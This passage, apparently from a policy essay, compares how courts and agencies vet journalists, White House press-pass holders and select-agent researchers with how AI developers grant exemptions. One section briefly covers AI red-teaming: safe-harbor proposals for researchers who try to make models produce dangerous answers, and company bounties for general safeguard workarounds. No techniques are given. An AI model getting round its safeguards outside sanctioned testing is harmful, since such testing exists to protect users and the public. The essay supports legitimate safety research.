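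A function test gives people a reason to invent a purpose. The von Bulow court could compare Reynolds's claim with her letters, her sworn testimony and her lawyer's concession. An AI developer usually has only an application form and perhaps some links, and it has to judge what applicants will do rather than what they have done. An applicant's employer and certificates are poor evidence of purpose, but they are much easier to check, which helps explain why developers rely on them.

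### Federal protection in 2026

Congress has never passed a general shield law for journalists. The latest attempt, the PRESS Act, would protect people who regularly gather news for the public, whether or not they work for an established outlet, with exceptions for terrorism and threats of imminent violence. The House passed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate in December 2024 when the Republican senator Tom Cotton blocked it at Trump's urging, according to *PRESS Act* by the media commentator Kennedy. In August 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How Do We Aggressively Lobby for Press Freedom Legislation* still listed it as a goal.

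Journalists facing federal investigators therefore depend heavily on the Justice Department's own rules. Under the first version, issued in 1970, prosecutors had to try other sources before a reporter, seek only information essential to the investigation, and get the attorney general's express approval. The *Branzburg* majority hoped that these rules might resolve most disputes. But a new administration can change the rules, and in 2025 the Trump administration withdrew Biden-era protections that had stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in most leak investigations.

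The Justice Department is preparing to change its media policy again. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ may make its media policy even worse* reports that on 1 December 2026 the department sent a draft to the White House budget office for final review. The draft covers journalists' records as well as questioning, arresting and charging journalists. Its text is secret, so the foundation, which campaigns for press freedom, is guessing when it predicts weaker protection. The guess is reasonable, since the department has pursued several reporters this year and judges have questioned whether it was following even the current rules.

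The government abandoned one of these efforts in July, when it admitted legal errors and withdrew demands that three New York Times reporters testify about their sources for articles on a jet that Qatar had given Trump (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist, has had less success. He helped report a September 2025 New York Times story about a failed US military operation in North Korea. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation* records that the Justice Department demanded Cole's phone records from AT&T that November. A grand jury subpoenaed him to testify about three months later. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources* adds that the department obtained the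 phone records secretly, and that a magistrate judge recommended rejecting Cole's request to cancel the subpoena in July 2026. A district judge was due to hear the matter on 19 November.

### Nobody applies in advance

The privilege has no application process, so the government keeps no list of approved journalists from which it could quietly remove a critic. A judge, rather than the party seeking the information, decides who qualifies. The judge considers one person and one demand at a time, gives reasons, and can be overruled on appeal. Officials in the trusted partner system, by contrast, approve names under secret criteria before anyone outside can challenge them.

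Even without a list, a hostile government can retaliate by choosing whom to investigate. But the lack of a list makes retaliation easier to see, at least when the target receives the subpoena. If investigators get the records from a phone company without telling the journalist, the journalist can't object in time.

Deciding later also leaves people unsure whether the privilege will apply. A source has to choose whether to talk years before a judge rules on the reporter's claim, and a freelancer may have to pay for a court case to find out. The trial judge in von Bulow's case fined Reynolds $500 a day for withholding her manuscript, though she didn't have to pay while she appealed. Deciding in advance at least lets applicants know whether they qualify, which matters to a testing firm that has promised a client a report by a set date.

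### Protecting security researchers after the fact

US law handles some security research in a similar way. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, so researchers who probe systems for flaws have long feared prosecution. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make systems or their users safer. It doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner.

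This is almost a pure function test, and having a certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. But it protects people only from federal charges, so states can still prosecute and companies can still sue. A later attorney general can also change the policy, as has happened with the rules for journalists.

Copyright law offers firmer but narrower protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the digital locks that protect software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Good-faith security research has had one since 2015. Researchers don't register, but if challenged they must show that they met conditions such as working on a lawfully acquired device or with the owner's permission. In 2024 the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research on bias and other flaws in generative AI, largely because the obstacles to it came from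 AI companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks.

Developers' terms of service often forbade the tests that outside researchers needed to run, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous answers, and a researcher who ran them risked losing an account or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, was a promise not to sue people who did good-faith research and reported flaws responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect the same people from account suspension. To provide it, developers could let universities or other independent bodies choose the researchers, or could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

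The second commitment is harder for a developer to make. A lawsuit comes after months of investigation, but a developer that sees an account extracting weapons instructions has to decide within minutes whether to cut it off. Letting a university vouch for researchers solves this by moving the decision back to when access is granted, but it excludes people whom no university will vouch for.

Developers have since opened more of their models to outside testing, but they mostly set the terms themselves. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for general ways around its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar workaround in biology, but it chose the participants and made them sign confidentiality agreements. The verification schemes of 2026 admit far more people, but they still fall well short of what Longpre and colleagues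 wanted because neither company offers an appeal to an independent body.

### When it is too late to judge afterwards

A safe harbour removes a punishment, but it can't make an AI model answer a request. To apply the approach used for journalists to AI capabilities, a developer would have to lift the block for everyone, keep records, and act against those who misused the answers. This would work well for many requests. If a model explains how a worm steals passwords and the reader turns out to be a thief, the harm is usually limited, and the developer can close the account and give its records to the police.

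The comparison with AI exemptions fails on timing. A judge rules on a journalist's privilege after the reporting but before the source's name comes out. In von Bulow's case, the trial judge read the investigators' reports privately and kept them from the other side while Reynolds appealed. The court could therefore take its time before anything irreversible happened, whereas the irreversible step may come a second after a model gives someone a working attack.

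Punishment also fails to deter people who don't mind dying, and even a willing defendant could never compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic.

Whether vetting is worth the money depends heavily on the size of the harm it could prevent. Suppose 10,000 people want a capability, one of them is malicious, and vetting costs $100 a person, or $1 million in total. If the malicious user would commit a $50,000 fraud, vetting costs twenty times as much as the crime, even if it always works. If that user would cause $5 billion of damage, vetting pays for itself with a one in 5,000 chance of stopping the attack. This calculation leaves out the harm to legitimate users whom vetting wrongly excludes, which could change the result in less extreme cases.

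Exploit writing falls between these extremes. A flaw in a small website may take its owner a weekend to fix, while an attack that spreads through hospitals can kill patients before anyone identifies the attacker. Judging afterwards is therefore a reasonable default for explanations and routine defensive work, but someone has to judge the user before the model answers requests for help with attacking critical infrastructure or making a pathogen more dangerous.

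## How are press passes granted, and can officials withhold them from critics?

A press pass, which officials grant in advance, admits a journalist to a building or event that is closed to the public. Unlike a journalist's privilege, it requires a list of journalists, because guards have to know whom to let in. A reporter who can't get a pass is still free to publish.

This makes a press pass a better comparison for AI access than a licence to publish. A security researcher whom Anthropic turns down can also keep working, though with weaker tools. Restricting either kind of access serves a real security purpose. A journalist with a White House pass, for example, may stand a few metres from the president. In both cases, whoever grants access may also dislike an applicant for reasons unrelated to security. The comparison is weaker on capacity, because the Oval Office holds only so many people,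 whereas a developer could admit another thousand firms if it had enough computing power and enough staff to vet them.

The White House has two levels of press access. A hard pass gives its holder general use of the press facilities from 5:30 a.m. to 10:30 p.m., and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) put this wider press corps at well over 1,000 journalists. A much smaller group, the press pool, follows the president into places too small for everyone, such as Air Force One, and shares its notes and video with the rest. According to *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (Boone, 2026), the White House Correspondents' Association, a group of journalists, chose the pool's members for decades. The White House began choosing them itself in February 2025. Courts have protected hard passes much more strongly than places in the pool.

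### Robert Sherrill's rejected application

Robert Sherrill was the Washington correspondent of *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. In the 1960s the Secret Service, which guards the president, refused him a White House pass and wouldn't tell him why. In his lawsuit, *Forcade v. Knight*, the trial judge traced the refusal to a 1966 memo about two incidents, the more serious of which was an assault on the press secretary to Florida's governor. The refusal may well have had nothing to do with Sherrill's politics, but he had no chance to dispute the facts or to argue that they didn't make him a threat to the president.

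The case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where Judge McGowan (1977), in *Robert Sherrill v. H. Stuart Knight*, wrote the opinion. The court accepted that presidents can choose whom they talk to. But the White House had opened its press facilities to journalists in general, so it could not exclude one of them arbitrarily or for less than compelling reasons. The court required four things:

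1. The Secret Service had to have a known standard. A broad one was enough: whether the applicant posed a physical danger to the president or the president's family serious enough to justify exclusion.
2. It had to tell a rejected applicant the facts behind the refusal.
3. The applicant had to have an opportunity to rebut those facts.
4. The Secret Service then had to give a final decision in writing, with reasons.

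The court did not order the Secret Service to give Sherrill a pass. It also did not require detailed criteria, because it trusted the agency's expertise in judging danger.

These steps require little more than a few letters and someone's time to read the reply. The Secret Service has had to follow them since 1977, even though its mistakes could get a president killed. It gives its reasons only to the applicant, so attackers learn little. This weakens the security argument for not telling people why they were denied an AI exemption, although a fraudster can reapply under a new name more easily than a White House correspondent can.

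Government lawyers took the decision to revoke a press pass seriously even for reporters from a hostile country. When officials considered revoking the passes of several reporters for Soviet news organisations, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Revocation of White House Press Passes* based its reasoning on Sherrill. By contrast, the June 2026 directive cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 without individual review.

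### Written rules can help the White House too

The next disputes were about reporters' behaviour. In November 2018 the White House suspended the pass of Jim Acosta, a CNN reporter who had argued with Trump at a press conference. CNN sued, and Judge Timothy Kelly ordered the White House to restore the pass because Acosta hadn't received due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing. The White House restored it and announced rules for press conferences, and CNN dropped the suit.

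The following year the White House suspended another reporter, Brian Karem, for 30 days after a shouting match in the Rose Garden. In Karem v. Trump (2020), the appeals court held that Karem had lacked fair notice that he could lose his pass for this. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes Judge David Tatel as saying the White House had long taken a "seemingly laissez-faire approach" to reporters' conduct. Officials couldn't suddenly rely on unwritten norms of professionalism, though they could still remove a disruptive journalist on the spot. AI developers could sensibly do the same, suspending a suspicious account at once but explaining the decision before making the suspension last a month.

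Tatel also observed that the White House could adopt penalties whenever it wished, as long as it wrote them down first. In 2023, Biden's White House introduced a written rule requiring hard-pass holders to have accreditation from a press gallery at Congress or the Supreme Court. Simon Ateba, who ran a website called Today News Africa and had repeatedly interrupted briefings to complain that the press secretary ignored him, lost his pass because he didn't have this accreditation.

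Ateba suspected that officials had written the rule to get rid of him. In Ateba v. Leavitt (2025), the appeals court ruled against him, finding the requirement reasonable and neutral towards journalists' viewpoints. He could still apply for day passes. If the rule was aimed at Ateba, it was poorly targeted, since hundreds of other passes also lapsed. But the decision shows that a neutral rule can exclude a troublesome reporter without the explanations Sherrill was owed, because the official only has to point out that a document is missing.

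### When journalists judge each other

The 2023 rule left part of the White House's decision on press passes to the congressional galleries. Separate galleries serve daily newspapers, periodicals, broadcasters and photographers. In each, accredited correspondents elect a committee of colleagues to judge applicants, and Congress has the final say. Anthropic similarly relies on outside accreditation when it asks testing firms for a CREST certificate.

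The system began as a defence against lobbyists, who in the 1870s were getting into the galleries by posing as reporters. The correspondents proposed rules, which the House adopted in 1879 and the Senate a few years later. The rules banned lobbying and limited the galleries to people who earned most of their living by sending telegraph dispatches to daily newspapers. The job requirement was a good test for exposing lobbyists, because a daily job that an editor pays for is hard to fake.

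The test worked against anyone whom daily newspapers wouldn't hire, though the rules didn't mention sex or race. Most women in the galleries sent their columns by post because editors wouldn't pay telegraph charges for them. About twenty women had places in 1879, and the new rules removed nearly all of them. Black reporters mostly wrote for weekly papers, since white-owned dailies rarely employed them and almost all Black newspapers were weeklies.

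In 1947 Louis Lautier applied to the daily gallery as correspondent for the Atlanta Daily World, a Black daily newspaper. The correspondents' committee refused him because he did most of his work for weeklies. Lautier appealed to the Senate Rules Committee, which ordered the gallery to admit him. Politicians corrected an exclusion that the profession had maintained for decades, which is a reason not to assume that peers will always be fairer than officials.

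In the early 1970s, Congress's periodical gallery refused to accredit Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products and takes no advertising. It refused because the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, campaigned for consumers, and the gallery's rules required independence from any association or institution. A trial judge found the exclusion unconstitutional in 1973. Two years later an appeals court reversed that decision, holding that seating reporters was a matter for Congress and that courts could not review its arrangements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

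The appeals court left a rejected magazine with no remedy except Congress itself, though soon afterwards it required the Secret Service to give reasons for denying press passes. A company choosing who should grant exemptions would need to ask whether anyone can overrule the granter, which can depend on the branch of government the granter belongs to.

The gallery's concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, but it can produce odd results. In 2014 the daily gallery refused SCOTUSblog, a leading source of news about the Supreme Court, because its publisher also practised law before that court. Still, one large advantage of peer review is that a senator who dislikes an article has no easy way to take away its author's pass. Presidents and defence secretaries have recently tried to take away passes over coverage they disliked.

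### The Associated Press and the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose style guide many other outlets follow, kept using the old name while acknowledging the new one. On 11 February, officials told the AP that it would lose access to the Oval Office, Air Force One and other limited spaces unless it changed its wording. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Associated Press v. Budowich* reports that officials soon barred the agency from some larger events too, including a news conference with India's prime minister.

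The AP sued three officials. They had openly stated their motive for excluding it, so the court could focus on whether that motive was lawful. On 8 April, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that if the government admits some journalists, it can't exclude others "because of their viewpoints". He ordered the White House to stop excluding the AP on that basis.

A week later the White House abolished the pool places reserved for the three main news agencies and made them take turns with newspapers. The AP, Reuters and Bloomberg all lost their regular places, although the AP had won its case and the other two hadn't sued. The White House promised in the new policy to ignore an outlet's viewpoint, and McFadden declined to find that the policy broke his order.

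In June the appeals court suspended most of McFadden's order while it considered the case. Judge Neomi Rao (2025), joined by one colleague, distinguished restricted spaces such as the Oval Office from the wider press facilities. The Free Speech Center's *Appeals court hands AP incremental loss* explains that the president could consider journalists' viewpoints when deciding who enters the restricted spaces. The majority did not extend this reasoning to the East Room, a large reception hall. The third judge dissented.

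The majority had a point, because presidents often invite friendly interviewers into their offices, and in Baltimore Sun Co. v. Ehrlich (2006) another appeals court let a governor tell his staff not to speak to two journalists. But the pool differs from an interview because its members watch on behalf of everyone who can't fit in the room. Choosing them for their sympathy therefore affects what the whole press corps can report.

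The full appeals court refused to step in that July. According to Roberts (2025), one of its judges noted that the June order set no precedent. The court scheduled the main argument for November 2025, and the case was still unresolved in late September 2026. By then, the temporary June order had governed press access to the Oval Office for more than fifteen months.

### The ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico

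On 18 September 2026 Trump announced that he was barring three outlets from the White House over coverage he called false and negative. NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026) reports that the ban covered more than 70 journalists. The outlets sued, and the case went to Judge Kelly, who had restored Acosta's pass eight years earlier.

Kelly ordered the White House to return the passes on 24 September. The administration had sent each outlet a letter listing stories it objected to, but only after imposing the ban. According to Gavel Grab's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico Reporters* (2026), the letters were unsigned and their standard of "objectionable reporting" was too vague. The government also argued that the coverage had endangered national security, a reason Trump's announcement hadn't mentioned.

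On 13 October Kelly extended the protection until the end of the lawsuit. This time he went beyond procedure and found that the outlets would probably also win under the First Amendment. "Simply put, that was viewpoint discrimination," he wrote, as quoted by Klasfeld and Kirschner (2026), in *New court ruling in the White House press credentials case*. If the White House had lost only on procedure, it could have held a hearing and imposed the same ban again. The government appealed the next day, according to Katz (2026), in *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling*. It had already told Kelly that it considered Sherrill wrongly decided.

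Getting the passes back did not restore the outlets' earlier access. On the day of Kelly's first order, CNN and MS NOW reporters returned to the White House grounds, but officials kept them away from Chinese leader Xi Jinping's arrival for a state dinner while admitting reporters from other networks. *3 US news outlets return to White House* (Noveck, Golden and Kellman, 2026) gives both outlets' accounts. On 5 October the White House excluded Politico from its turn in the pool on Air Force One. Kelly's order of 13 October covered hard passes and didn't mention the pool. *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the outlets were back in court by the end of the month, saying that officials still kept them out of the Oval Office and off Air Force One.

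CNN's four competitors in the pool that films the president took the unusual step of refusing to film him without CNN, and for days the pool provided no live video. Trump complained online that the networks had missed the state dinner. The boycott hurt because the president wants to be on television. Security firms have less power over whoever controls access to an AI model, and they may gain customers when a rival is excluded.

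### The Pentagon's pledge

The Pentagon tried to change the conditions for holding a press pass. A policy announced in September 2025 required media organisations to pledge not to gather information, even if unclassified, unless officials had authorised its release, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026). The version issued on 6 October let officials revoke the credentials of anyone they judged a "security or safety risk", and asking for unauthorised information could count towards that judgment, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rebukes Hegseth, Says Pentagon Violated Court Order* explains.

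Most major outlets refused to sign and handed in their passes. They included Fox News and Newsmax, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's restrictive press access policy* (2026), so the protest extended beyond Trump's critics. But the Pentagon could replace these outlets more easily than the White House could replace four television networks. The New York Times alleged in a lawsuit that December that officials had given new credentials to pro-Trump outlets and praised them as "willing to serve" (summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*).

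On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that key parts of the policy violated the First Amendment and the right to due process. He permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing them and ordered it to return the credentials of seven Times reporters. The Pentagon responded by closing the reporters' workspace and requiring an escort for every journalist in the building. On 9 April Friedman found that this evaded his ruling. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him saying the department can't "reinstate an unlawful policy under the guise of taking 'new' action".

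The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can Require Press Escorts, US Appeals Court Says* (2026) reports that on 27 April a divided panel let the department keep requiring escorts while the case continued. The Times challenged the escort rule in a second suit, and in July the appeals court again sided with the government, voting two to one to leave the rule in force (CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026).

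The Pentagon's escort rule probably harms investigative reporting more than coverage based on official announcements, because a journalist who has to walk everywhere with a Pentagon employee will have trouble meeting a source who is afraid of the Pentagon. The rule has some justification in a building full of military secrets, and it treats friendly and hostile reporters alike, at least on paper.

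### How officials kept their discretion

Sherrill's procedure worked best for journalists who already had a pass. Acosta, Karem and the three outlets all got theirs back, the outlets after only six days. It helped that Trump had publicly announced his motive. An official who cited a lack of space without mentioning politics would have been much harder to beat in court. A company left off the secret trusted partner list has no such announcement to use as evidence.

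Officials who lost in court often kept control by changing what access a pass gave. The AP could enter the White House but had no guarantee of entering the Oval Office, and Pentagon reporters could have credentials but not walk around alone. AI access tiers make this easy, since a user can keep an exemption while the most useful models move to a higher tier. This has already happened to individuals with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had a political motive, but an official with one could limit a critic's access in the same way without revoking the exemption.

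Changing the criteria was an even safer way to exclude a critic, as the Ateba case showed. A granter who wanted to exclude an annoying researcher could require a certificate that the researcher lacked, and the rule would look neutral. The best evidence against such a rule would be its timing and the number of harmless people it also excluded. Outsiders can check those only if the granter publishes both the old and new criteria.

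An AI user denied an exemption would have a weaker legal claim than these journalists had, for the same reasons that the American permit cases offer little direct help. Anthropic and OpenAI could still adopt Sherrill's four steps voluntarily, and Anthropic's published standards for testing firms already include much of the first.

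## How are people vetted to handle dangerous research materials?

Scientists in the United States who want to work with anthrax or Ebola need the government's permission. The grounds for refusal are public and a rejected scientist can appeal, so applicants get much of the procedure that Robert Sherrill had to sue for. Anthrax bacteria can be grown to develop a vaccine or a weapon, and officials can learn little about the purpose from the bacteria themselves, so they check the people and the building. People who use banned drugs, radioactive sources or made-to-order DNA in their research face different checks, some of them much easier to get past.

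### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Two agencies run the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, covers threats to animals and plants. A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent goes through these steps:

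1. It checks the official list, which includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. Anyone can ask in writing for officials to exempt a weakened strain. If they agree, they publish the exemption so that other laboratories can use it.
2. The institution registers. It describes its rooms, the agents it wants, the work it plans and the people who will have access, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. Under the rules in the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, a certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years.
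3. The institution names a responsible official, who must have the authority to act for it. This person has to be physically present at the site, not just available by phone, and must make sure that someone inspects every registered room each year.
4. Each person who will have access sends the FBI an application form with a photograph and, the first time, fingerprints. The FBI then searches electronic records for anything that disqualifies the applicant. "Access" includes being able to get hold of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval too.
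5. CDC or APHIS approves or refuses the person. Approval lasts up to three years.
6. People who will handle the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must also pass an assessment by their own employer.
7. Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any records. The laboratory must be able to show what is in each freezer, who took it out and who entered the room.

A clinical laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's specimen doesn't need to register, provided it keeps the specimen secure, reports the finding, and destroys the specimen or sends it to a registered laboratory, usually within seven days. Without this exemption, hospitals would regularly break the law when they test blood samples. The exemption depends on what the laboratory does, sets a deadline, and places little burden on the hospital. A similar exemption would have suited the worm analyst.

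### Who can't get approval

The U.S. Code bars nine kinds of "restricted person" from possessing a select agent. They include people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, people convicted of such a crime, fugitives, and unlawful drug users. Foreigners are restricted if they are in the country illegally, or if they are citizens of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism and are not permanent U.S. residents. The remaining categories are people whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent or committed to an institution, people with a dishonourable military discharge, and members or agents of terrorist organisations. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

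Most of these grounds are facts that a clerk can look up, which leaves little room for favouritism or for an FBI employee to reject a scientist whose politics they dislike. But the grounds are crude, because they exclude someone for life over a fraud conviction from thirty years ago and may not exclude a person who has told friends about fantasies of mass murder.

According to the eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, officials also have discretion to refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being a foreign agent. They may also refuse anyone when this is "necessary to protect public health and safety". That last ground is about as vague as Ethiopia's rule on the national interest and would be the obvious one for a hostile official to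 use.

A rejected scientist has 180 days to appeal in writing, and an institution has 30. The appeal goes to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose own department may have made the original decision, so the review isn't independent. But the Secretary's decision counts as the government's final action, which generally lets the applicant go to court. Applicants rejected by Anthropic or OpenAI have no equivalent process.

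The rules also let a responsible official request a faster FBI check, and one accepted reason is a short visit by a "prominent researcher". This openly favours famous scientists in a small way, but it does limited harm because the standard stays the same and officials must give their decision in writing.

### How employers judge character

In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) then added requirements for these "Tier 1" agents to the existing rules. Employers now have to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards.

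The government leaves most of the vetting method to institutions. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* notes that an employer may already have a person's criminal, work and education history from hiring. After that, staff must report incidents or conditions that could make them or their colleagues unsafe to work with dangerous agents, and the employer might add annual performance reviews. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says no forms are required. Inspectors read the institution's plan and records, interview staff, and check at a minimum that a formal programme exists and that everyone involved has enrolled and been trained.

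This division of work is sensible because the FBI is good at searching databases, while a supervisor is much more likely to notice that someone has started drinking at lunch or working alone at midnight. It also means that inspectors mostly check whether a suitability programme exists, rather than whether the employer judges people well. A university that depends on a star scientist's grants has a reason to be lenient with that scientist. For smallpox, the government also requires a Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

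### How many people are refused

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report. Universities and colleges made up 36% of the institutions, and state and local government bodies made up another 29%. Just over half of all institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents.

The programme granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and refused 18 people, about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one had been formally found mentally incompetent. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. In earlier years back to 2015, annual refusals ranged from 10 to 30.

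Nobody on the 2024 list was refused for links to terrorism. The low numbers could mean that the checks deter dangerous people from applying, that employers screen them out first, or that hardly any dangerous people want these jobs. The report's data can't show which explanation is right, or how many people passed who shouldn't have.

Institutions rarely lose their registration. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and the programme suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records. Registered and unregistered laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory later recovered its missing material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record keeping.

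Approval can take years. Of the 15 new applications the programme considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one of the seven it approved dated from 2019. An AI developer would need to decide faster, because the model in question would be out of use after five years.

The programme also offers a useful alternative to the White House's secrecy about trusted partners. Officials can keep the list of vetted people secret while disclosing how people get onto it. The programme stores the names of approved people in a secure database, presumably so that terrorists can't look them up, but publishes the criteria, the number of refusals, the reasons for them and the results of appeals.

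### What the rules cost research

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues tried to measure the damage in a May 2010 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus published before and after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which introduced most of the rules described above. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that can make people ill but wasn't subject to the new rules.

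The number of papers rose, new authors kept joining the field and more organisations worked together, but each paper cost far more. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that for every $1 million of funding, anthrax papers fell from 17 to 3 and Ebola papers from 14 to 6. The cost of an anthrax paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* puts the increase at roughly two- to fivefold and adds that the laws restricted international collaboration. The number of Ebola papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell.

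Rapid growth in funding may explain part of the increase, although the headline of The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* blames it all on bureaucracy. The Bush administration greatly increased funding for this research over the same period. New money goes into buildings, equipment and training newcomers, so a field that suddenly gets several times its old budget will usually produce fewer papers per dollar, even without new paperwork. The *Klebsiella* comparison helps to rule out changes that affected all of microbiology, but it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the biodefence money, because *Klebsiella* research presumably got little of that money. Papers are also an imperfect measure of research meant to produce vaccines and drugs.

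In his 2010 order, available from CustomsMobile, President Obama acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. *Pathogen Security*, a review article, describes a more worrying objection from the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman. They argued that the rules might hinder work on treatments and vaccines, leaving society more vulnerable to the diseases the rules were meant to keep out of terrorists' hands. AI developers could likewise leave software more vulnerable if they shut out the people who fix it.

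The study measured the combined effect of inventories, locked freezers, transfer permits, inspections and personnel checks. An AI developer has no physical materials to secure, so checking its users should cost much less than the study's figures suggest. The delay and the loss of foreign collaborators could apply more directly to AI access.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins held a security clearance and had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek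 charges.

Investigators identified Ivins by using genetic tests to trace the spores to a single flask that he had created and looked after. Few people had ever had access to the flask, and investigators examined each of them and ruled out everyone but Ivins.

No jury tested this conclusion, and some of Ivins's colleagues never accepted it. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response* points out that the committee didn't review the rest of the case, which included Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before each mailing and his attempts to mislead investigators. The case against him is fairly strong, though circumstantial.

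If the FBI is right, Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001. He was the sort of person a vetting scheme would approve. The list of restricted persons became law only on 26 October 2001, after the letters had gone out, but Ivins went on working at the laboratory for years under the new rules. The Justice Department describes emails from before the attacks in which he wrote about his worsening mental health. These didn't make him a restricted person, because the law's mental health criteria cover only formal findings of incompetence and commitments to an institution. In 2011 a panel of outside experts, mostly psychiatrists, reported that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from his clearance if the Army had followed it up.

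The employer assessments for Tier 1 agents address this gap. They depend on colleagues being willing to report each other, and they give a troubled scientist a reason to avoid treatment that might go on their record, but they still look more promising than improving the database search.

The investigation also shows the danger of acting on suspicion. In August 2002, the FBI's interest in another former Army researcher, Steven Hatfill, became widely known. He had previously had almost unrestricted access to the same strain of anthrax, seemed to understand how to spread it by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. In 2008, the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Under the current rules, officials could refuse access to someone in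 Hatfill's position if an agency reasonably suspected that person of a terrorist crime, and the evidence that cleared Hatfill took years to arrive.

### Drug research and the cannabis monopoly

Researchers who want to study heroin, LSD or another drug in Schedule I, the most restricted category of US drug law, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). They traditionally submitted a research protocol with their application. The health department judged the researcher's competence and the study's scientific merit, and the DEA checked the security arrangements. The government therefore assessed whether the research was worth doing as well as whether the researcher could be trusted with the drug. OpenAI does something similar when it asks whether biology research has "clear public benefit".

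Congress loosened these rules in the HALT Fentanyl Act, which Trump signed in July 2025. The new procedure covers research that certain federal departments conduct or fund, and studies of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration already allows scientists to test in people. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can send the DEA a notice and start 30 days later. If a scientist isn't registered, the DEA has 45 days to grant a registration or begin formal proceedings to refuse it. The Act also lets a registered researcher's staff work without their own registrations and one registration cover several sites in the same city or county.

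These are good changes, especially the deadlines. An agency that doesn't act by the deadline must now let an established researcher begin, whereas before, the easiest way to refuse was to do nothing. The law also lets one agency's review replace a second review by another. But privately funded scientists outside the drug approval system can't use the fast route, even for identical work.

A licensing system can go badly wrong without corruption, as happened with research cannabis in the United States. From 1968, the University of Mississippi grew cannabis for research under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal agency whose main job was to study the harm that drugs cause. For about half a century, the university was the only place in the country with a DEA registration to grow it for research. Researchers complained that the cannabis was weak, of poor quality and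 quite unlike what people bought in the growing number of states where it was legal.

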